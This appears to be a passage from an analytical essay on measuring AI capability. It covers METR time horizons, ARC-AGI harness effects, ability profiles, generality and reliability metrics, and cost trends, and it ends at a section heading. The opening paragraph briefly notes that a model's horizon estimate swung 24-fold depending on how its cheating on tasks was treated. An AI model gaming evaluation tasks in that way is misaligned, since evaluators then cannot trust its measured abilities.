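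In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated. The estimates differ by a factor of about 24, which is more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every 89 days. The higher estimate is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR doesn't trust its task suite, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The lower estimate is within the range METR can measure, but it is valid only if the treatment of cheating behind it was fair.

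### Longer tasks and a second index

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues presented TH2, the new version of METR's suite. It adds longer tasks, so METR should again have some that the best models fail. But timing several people on a task that takes many days or weeks is expensive, and Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. The human times for longer tasks may therefore be less certain.

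The update also includes a separate index, the MCI, so METR no longer relies on the horizon alone. An appendix provides diagnostics for the horizon. A month earlier, Fithian had recommended that people read horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

Others have tried to get past the 16-hour limit by calculating horizons from a capability index. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in ECI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figures. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But these calculations assume that a relationship observed at shorter horizons continues at longer ones, and the tasks needed to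 test that assumption are missing.

### How far to trust the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too weak to support any conclusion. HCAST's developers recruited people mainly through the professional network of METR's employees. These 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR's first study used 286 successful ones, about three for each HCAST task. Witkin argues that times from three people in the same network can't show how long software engineers in general would take.

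He also objects that paying the testers $50 to $100 an hour rewarded slow work, but the bonuses countered this. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate for each hour of the average time on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. At $80 an hour and an average of 4 hours, taking an extra hour would have earned someone $80 but could have cost them a $320 bonus. With about three people on each task, many would have had a real chance of being fastest. The scheme therefore encouraged slow work less than hourly pay alone would have, although someone with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to take longer.

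Errors in the human times appear to affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), used code written almost entirely by AI to repeat METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the times. The horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

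If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's objections therefore weaken the claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon much more than the claim that horizons double every four months.

The known errors also run in both directions. METR averages only successful attempts, so it ignores people who worked for hours and gave up. ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR believes its times are too long as a guide to ordinary work, because its testers are like new hires who have never seen the project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster.

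If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, and a factor of ten equals about 13. A forecaster looking several years ahead can tolerate errors of that size, but they are too large for a manager deciding what to give an AI system this week, because a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take the manager's own staff little more than an hour.

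METR's estimate of the doubling time could be wrong if it gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who finished them unusually quickly. The long tasks would then look too short relative to the short ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

Contamination could have the opposite effect. Witkin reports that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are more likely to be in newer models' training data. If so, part of the apparent growth comes from memorization. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

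### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's original tasks also differ from most jobs in ways that make them easier. Kwa and colleagues listed the main differences: a program can score every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom causes failure, and little changes unless the AI changes it. They rated the tasks that take a minute or more on 16 such factors, and no model tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

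A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* replies that the trend was similar for the messier and the cleaner tasks. If that holds, messiness lowers what a model can do today but, like an error in the human times, barely changes how fast models improve.

The essay's stronger argument against this is that models may improve fastest on exactly the tasks that are easy to turn into a benchmark, because developers can usually train an AI on any check of its success that a program can run. The trend itself would then be a misleading guide to other work. Results on the messier half of METR's tasks can't rule this out, because a program scored those too. METR has since found that agents perform substantially worse when they are assessed on all of their work and not just on whether it passes automatic tests. That finding doesn't show whether progress is also slower by the stricter standard.

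The essay also questions whether time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The problem also exists among ordinary software tasks, since Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. And the time horizon does not seem to explain why some people achieve more than others, since nobody would describe Isaac Newton as having an unusually long one.

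The Newton comparison is the weakest part of the essay. One commenter points out that AI systems may have different bottlenecks from people, so a measure could be useful for AI even if it is useless for comparing scientists. Another defends the horizon as an observed regularity, which can help with prediction before anyone can explain it. The essay accepts that this is possible in principle but sees little evidence that the regularity extends to the abilities people worry about most.

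Kwa and colleagues also tested the regularity outside their main set of tasks, on SWE-bench Verified and on code changes from METR's own projects. Both tests use software tasks with results that are fairly easy to check, so they provide little evidence about work such as choosing a research question or running a negotiation. Marcus makes the same complaint about the chart in general. A 16-hour horizon in software does not show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

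METR has found that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Two fields whose horizons differ by a factor of 100 are 6.6 doublings apart. If both horizons doubled every four months, the field with the shorter horizon would be a little over two years behind. If its horizon doubled only every eight months, the gap would keep growing.

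## The case for a profile of separate abilities

If a system's time horizon is a hundred times longer in one field than in another, no single horizon describes it well. Some researchers therefore prefer an ability profile, which reports a separate score for each ability. They argue that a high score on a narrow test is weak evidence of general competence, and that an average can hide the one weakness that stops a system from doing a job.

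A robotics test from November 2026 shows that an average can hide large differences between tasks. Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average of 71 out of 100. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. For someone who wants a robot to do laundry, the laundry result is more useful than the average. This unevenness is an example of jaggedness, the tendency of AI systems to exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

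One weakness ruins a job only if nothing else can make up for it. Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing that treat ability as a list of skills a person either has or lacks. Answering 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction. In one version of these models, a person who lacks even one required skill can succeed only by guessing. In another, any one of the skills is enough, because there are several ways to reach the answer. If a job involves ten skills and a system has nine of them, its average across the skills is 90% in both versions, but it nearly always fails in the first and nearly always succeeds in the second. Real jobs lie somewhere between. The simulated robot was bad at grasping, yet it sometimes got a box onto a shelf by pressing it between its palms, though this didn't help with the laundry.

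### Why skill is not the same as generality

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why a narrow score can mislead. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things too. But the engineers of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, built in its chess skill rather than having it learn the game as a person would, and their methods were of little use for anything except similar board games.

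Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data, it could play very well but still fail if the game changed. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was a less extreme case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

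Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. A test of this must control for what a system already knows and use tasks its developers could not prepare for. He accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a system to do a particular task, such as playing chess.

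The argument supports only part of the case for profiles, because learning efficiency could itself be a single number. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness supports more of it. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so researchers could calculate a general fitness score. But a high score would not mean that a person could do any physical task, and experts would still disagree about which separate physical abilities to list. Similarly, a general factor in AI benchmarks shows that the benchmarks have something in common, but not that a system with a high score can do tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.

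### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting, and no two are alike. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

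| Version | Task | Early result | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps or rules combined | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

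The competition winners and GPT-6 Astra worked under different conditions, so the table gives only a rough idea of the pace. Still, each version was beaten faster than the one before. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), larger language models alone brought little progress on ARC-AGI-1, and the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2 takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, but it was beaten in less than two years. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that four competition teams have now passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

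These gains could mean that AI systems had become better at learning, or that developers had again produced skill by training on data. The foundation thinks both happened. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few puzzles are really new to the model. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's color codes in its reasoning, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, though the instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

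ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 turn-based games are public, and the private games are harder and deliberately different. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

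The score rewards efficiency as well as success:

level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed, and a is the number the AI system took. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total and the first is worth a fifteenth. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped this scoring method would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

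The comparison is only partial. The score counts actions in the game but not the model's internal reasoning or training data, even though Chollet's definition of intelligence treats prior knowledge and experience as essential. The top of the scale is also well above average human performance. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

### One model with two scores

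GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed to expose a basic weakness. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize traced their failures to three recurring kinds of error. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that, on the same 55 private games, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

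The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and summarized its old messages. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

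For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI and ARC Prize read the result differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and the company argues that evaluators should use the settings that real products use. ARC Prize regards the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own developer's tools. Both positions are reasonable, but it is not reasonable to compare one model's score from one setup with another model's score from the other. TNW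 notes that many reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. But the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is far more open-ended.

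GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure general competence by itself. Astra's near-perfect score probably does show that it learned unfamiliar games efficiently. Memorizing the public games would have helped little with the private ones, which were very different, although training on huge numbers of invented games might have helped more. Yet Astra averaged only 46.1 on the robot benchmark, even with five practice runs per task, so its ability to learn new games did not mean it could learn whatever a household job required.

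### How researchers draw up a profile

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the dominant account of human cognitive abilities in psychology, and give each up to 10 points. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people, and add AI benchmarks where these fit. Their profiles of two OpenAI models were:

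| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but GPT-5 still scored zero on storing long-term memories. An employee who forgot each day's work by the next morning would be useless in many jobs, even if they were very good at mathematics. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model a long record of earlier work to read, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can make an AI system look more generally capable than it is. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a workaround can achieve, at least within a single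 game.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) starts from the tasks instead. A language model rates what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time, much like a 50% time horizon.

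A profile of separate abilities helps predict which questions a system will answer correctly. Suppose a system has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that requires 3 in reasoning and 4 in science, although its average ability is respectable. Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings could predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, even on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. They also found that many benchmarks require abilities other than the one they are supposed to test, which is a failure of construct validity.

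The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote its *AI Capability Indicators* (2025) for policymakers. Experts rate AI on nine scales, each with five levels, where level 5 is equivalent to human ability. They put the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined scale of knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. These ratings are now out of date. The levels are also only ordinal, so the steps between them may not be equal.

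Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. It recommends comparing each AI system's results with the full range of results among human adults, which would show whether the system beats most people or only the lowest scorers.

### Generality as a measure of its own

A profile shows where a system is strong, but not whether its failures follow a sensible pattern. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which people consider a general tool for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, even if it handled very large ones. On this view, a general system succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails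 only above it.

Their measure is:

generality = 1 / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

Each σ² is the variance of the system's scores on tasks of one level of difficulty. If the system does equally well on all the tasks at a level, the variance there is zero. Suppose three systems take pass-or-fail tests at four levels:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
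| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | Infinite |
| B | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The averages are identical, but a user can rely on A for any task at the first two levels. C fails half of even the easiest tasks, perhaps because it has specialized in one kind of task. GPT-5 showed something like C's pattern when it always solved some METR tasks and never solved others of similar length.

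Generality doesn't measure how capable a system is. A system that failed every task would have infinite generality, so the measure should be used with an estimate of ability. The two are sometimes enough to compare systems completely. If two systems are both perfectly general and one can do harder tasks, that one can do everything the other can.

The result also depends on whether difficulty is measured for AI systems or for humans. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated it from the results of AI systems on video games. If every AI system does badly at laundry and well at warehouse navigation, one that can navigate but can't load a washing machine looks perfectly general by this method, but jagged if difficulty is based on what humans find hard. Estimates from AI results can be odd in other ways too. On the Atari game Tennis, the hardest in the researchers' data, weaker systems tended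 to do better than stronger ones, possibly because a player can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

### Whose abilities, and which ones

Psychologists based their categories on which test results correlate in people, and AI results may correlate differently. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A person with that profile is hard to imagine, since people learn mathematics by remembering it. Jo and Wilson add that the same behavior can mean different things in people and AI systems. For example, a slow answer may show that a person found the question hard, or only that an AI system's server was busy.

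*ARC-AGI-3* suggests a more serious mismatch. It explains jaggedness by arguing that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, works well only in fields where the model has enough knowledge and developers can check answers exactly. If so, a "reasoning" score based on mathematics is weak evidence about reasoning in a negotiation, and a profile should be divided by field as well as by mental ability. The best reply is the predictive test that Zhou and colleagues used. Categories that predict success on unfamiliar tasks are useful even if they came from the study of people. However, success on benchmark questions is weaker evidence about long or messy work.

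There is also no agreed list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, while the OECD has separate scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence. The laundry failure would therefore count against a system in the OECD's profile but not in the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Supporters of a general score can also argue that each extra dimension should have to be justified, because Ho and colleagues predicted most of the variation on individual benchmarks with one number.

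The last difficulty is that a profile often doesn't show which system is ahead overall. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but loses by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Even a clear overall leader may not lead on most tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon topped Artificial Analysis's combined index but came first on only four of its nine tests. Anyone who wants an overall ranking from a profile has to decide how much each ability counts.

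Comparisons over time are often easier. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, and better on seven, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. The size of GPT-5's lead does depend on the weights, and someone who cared only about long-term memory would have seen no progress.

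## The case for counting cost, reliability and human help

Two AI systems can have the same ability profile even if one finishes a job on its first attempt for a few cents and the other needs a hundred attempts and an engineer to find the one that worked. People who want to count cost, reliability and human help argue that these systems are not equally good, and that a new system can be an advance without scoring higher on any test.

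*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists the resources that test scores usually leave out: data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, hardware, computation, network facilities and time. Developers spend some of these resources once, while users spend others repeatedly. With some early speech recognition systems, for example, each user spent hours adapting the program to their voice. If a system costs $1 million to develop and $50 to adapt to each user, the cost per user is $1,050 with a thousand users but $51 with a million.

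Automation can also leave other people worse off. Companies cut their labor costs by replacing call-centre staff with phone menus and voice recognition, but their customers lost time and got frustrated. Counting only the companies' costs would make the change look like pure progress.

### Two ways to judge an advance

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest judging an advance by its utility to a particular user, meaning the value of the results minus all the costs. When users want different things, or nobody knows what they want, one can use the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without being worse on another. A new system is then an advance if it extends the frontier.

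Suppose there are four systems:

| System | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | $0.10 |
| Q | 75% | $1 |
| R | 70% | $2 |
| S | 90% | $6 |

P, Q and S are on the frontier, but R is not, because Q succeeds more often and costs less. For a user who values each success at $2, P is worth $1.10 per task (60% of $2, minus 10 cents), Q is worth 50 cents, and S loses $4.20. For a user who values each success at $50, S is worth $39, Q $36.50 and P $29.90. P is therefore the best choice for the first user and S for the second. Q is the best choice for anyone who values a success at between $6 and about $33.

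Suppose a developer releases a system that succeeds 75% of the time for 20 cents. It extends the frontier and makes Q obsolete, though it sets no record for accuracy. The first user gains 20 cents per task by switching to it, but the second should stay with S.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this approach on DeepMind's board-game systems, comparing their playing strength, computation and reliance on human players. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were on the frontier, but AlphaGo Fan was not, because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and without learning from human games. AlphaZero was a breakthrough because it could learn chess and shogi as well as Go, but it also fell short of the frontier because the comparison did not count generality. An important advance can therefore fall short of the frontier if the comparison leaves out the measure that improved.

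A second comparison covered systems that played Atari games. Its frontier included Best Linear, one of the oldest and simplest systems, alongside much stronger recent ones. Researchers paid little attention to computation at first and more later. Many of the computation figures were rough estimates because the original papers seldom gave full ones. None of the papers in either comparison reported hardware, although Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered it relevant to all of them.

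### What a higher score costs

Developers can often raise a model's score by paying for more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University warned about this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), which METR (2026) quotes in a comparison of ability measures. They cite AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, which solved close to 0% of its problems with one attempt each, over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

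Evaluators can deal with this by fixing the budget and comparing scores, or by fixing the score and comparing costs. The best system can depend on which method they use. In the table above, Q is the best system for a user who can spend $1 per task, but P is the cheapest way to reach 60%.

Another measure, cost-of-pass, divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. It comes to 17 cents for P, $1.33 for Q and $6.67 for S, so P looks best for everyone, provided that users can recognise a success and every retry has the same chance of working. But GPT-5 always failed about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon, and more retries would not have solved those.

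Human help can cost far more than the AI system. Suppose a person could do a task for $100, or check an AI system's attempt for $20 and redo the task if the attempt failed. If the system costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time, the average cost is $31: $1 for the system, $20 for checking and $10 for redoing failures. If it succeeds only 15% of the time, the average cost is $106, so the person would do better without it, even though a rise from 0% to 15% on a test might look like progress.

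### How often it works

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of 100-step jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming that every step has to succeed and that the steps are independent. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore more than double the share of jobs a system completes. For this reason, some researchers count the "nines" of reliability (90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three), where each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

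Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that sees an error message can often fix its mistake, so one failed step need not ruin the job. Failures can also cluster in a few jobs. A system that gets every step wrong in one job out of 100 and every step right in the others succeeds on 99% of steps and completes 99% of jobs. Dependence can also make things worse. A wrong assumption in step 3 may spoil the next 97 steps, and testing steps separately would not reveal this. The 37% figure shows why small error rates matter, but it does not predict how any particular agent will do.

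The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons shows how much the required success rate matters, but not whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to measure whether agents get the same result when they repeat a task, and whether they cope with small changes, such as a user writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". It also measures whether agents can predict when they are likely to fail, and how much harm their failures do.

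Their formula for consistent results is:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves each task in half of its runs has a consistency of 0, even though both have an accuracy of 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their overall reliability score leaves out harm, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

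Part of the slow improvement in reliability scores may come from how they are calculated. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent, and if it predicts its failures, it is perfectly predictable too. A better model that solves the task half the time scores 0 for consistency instead of 1, although almost any user would prefer it. Such reliability scores, like the measure of generality, therefore mean little without a measure of ability.

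### When a person becomes the better buy

The expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) proposed in July, combines cost and ability in one figure. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents have tended to do better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones, so a person is the better buy only when the budget is above the horizon.

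METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR concluded that a 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the hours on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each improvement. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model fees, and had them start from a version that already trained in about 86 seconds.

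GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. That amount bought a speedup of about 1.3% from either the model or a person. With $10,000, a person would be expected to achieve about 4%, while Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. The project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of that gain, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

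These horizons are very uncertain because they depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If human work costs $1,000 per 1% speedup, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, below GPT-5.5's $160. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Even $14,400 is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the project.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The experiment also left out people working with AI, who might do better than people or AI alone. If agents beat people at every budget, the curves for agents and people will no longer cross, and there will be no horizon to report.

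Cost may matter less than this approach suggests. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, buyers seldom face an agent that can do the job but costs too much, and a measure of ability alone gives them most of the information they need.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that cost could still distort the trend in time horizons. If horizons and costs both triple each year, agents cost the same relative to people. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive even as METR's chart keeps rising, because part of that rise comes from developers spending more.

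Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to test this. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50% horizon had not risen from one leading model to the next. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis capped AI spending at 1/32 of human cost. This is good evidence that extra spending did not drive the trend on METR's tasks. But the ratio includes only successful runs and leaves out the cost of having people check the results, so it makes agents look cheaper than they would be in practice.

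### Is a completed task getting cheaper?

AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The cost of a task depends on the price of a token and on how many tokens the model uses. If the price halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

Researchers have measured the fall in prices in several ways. Epoch AI looked at the price per token of models that reach a fixed score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running a benchmark at a fixed level of performance. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI also counted the tokens models use, in a report that Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* summarizes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with estimates of the models' abilities to build a price index like those economists use for computers.

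| Source | What became cheaper | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token at a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Emberson and Roodman | A test question at a fixed score | 13-fold a year |
| Zhu | A token at constant ability | 1.7-fold a year (about 40%) |
| Zhu | A completed task | No clear rise or fall |

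In Emberson and Roodman's most dramatic example, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly in January 2025, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

Much of the disagreement comes from whose costs the researchers considered. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. But this difference can't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price per token fell by about 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, compared with about 92% for a 13-fold fall. The studies also cover different periods and tests, and some cheap models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests.

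Zhu's estimate also depends on the benchmarks. Leaving out six that might be contaminated barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from about 40% to 29%, with a margin of error wide enough to include no fall at all. Calculating a price index requires knowing how far apart two models are, not just which ranks higher.

The result for completed tasks is not evidence against Emberson and Roodman. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest at some level. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on completed tasks for lack of evidence.

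There is therefore good evidence that answering a test question at a fixed level of accuracy has become much cheaper. It is less certain that longer tasks have too. A workshop version of *The Price of Progress* found a considerable fall in cost on GPQA Diamond but could not establish one on SWE-bench Verified, and Emberson and Roodman's five benchmarks cover only mathematics, science questions and games.

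### Do today's costs matter for the future?

If costs fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Critics can therefore argue that forecasters should ask only whether an AI system can do a task at all, since any task it can do will soon be cheap. This is a good argument when a single success is enough to matter, as with solving a mathematical problem or carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid.

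It is less convincing for everyday work. The 13-fold fall applies to abilities that already exist. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the fall slows from about 66% a quarter when models first reach a given level of ability to 32% two years later. People who always want the best model may save nothing. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Cheaper models also do little to reduce the cost of human help. In the earlier example, where the AI system cost $1 and a person's checking and repairs cost $30, making the system free would save only about 3%.

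Cost also determines who can use an ability. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that a powerful ability is riskier when it needs few resources, because malicious people can then afford it. Suppose a laboratory can do something dangerous for $1 million, and the danger becomes widespread once anyone can do it for $10. Society would have about four and a half years to prepare if the cost fell 13-fold each year, and about 23 years if it fell by only 40% a year.

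## The case for judging by real work

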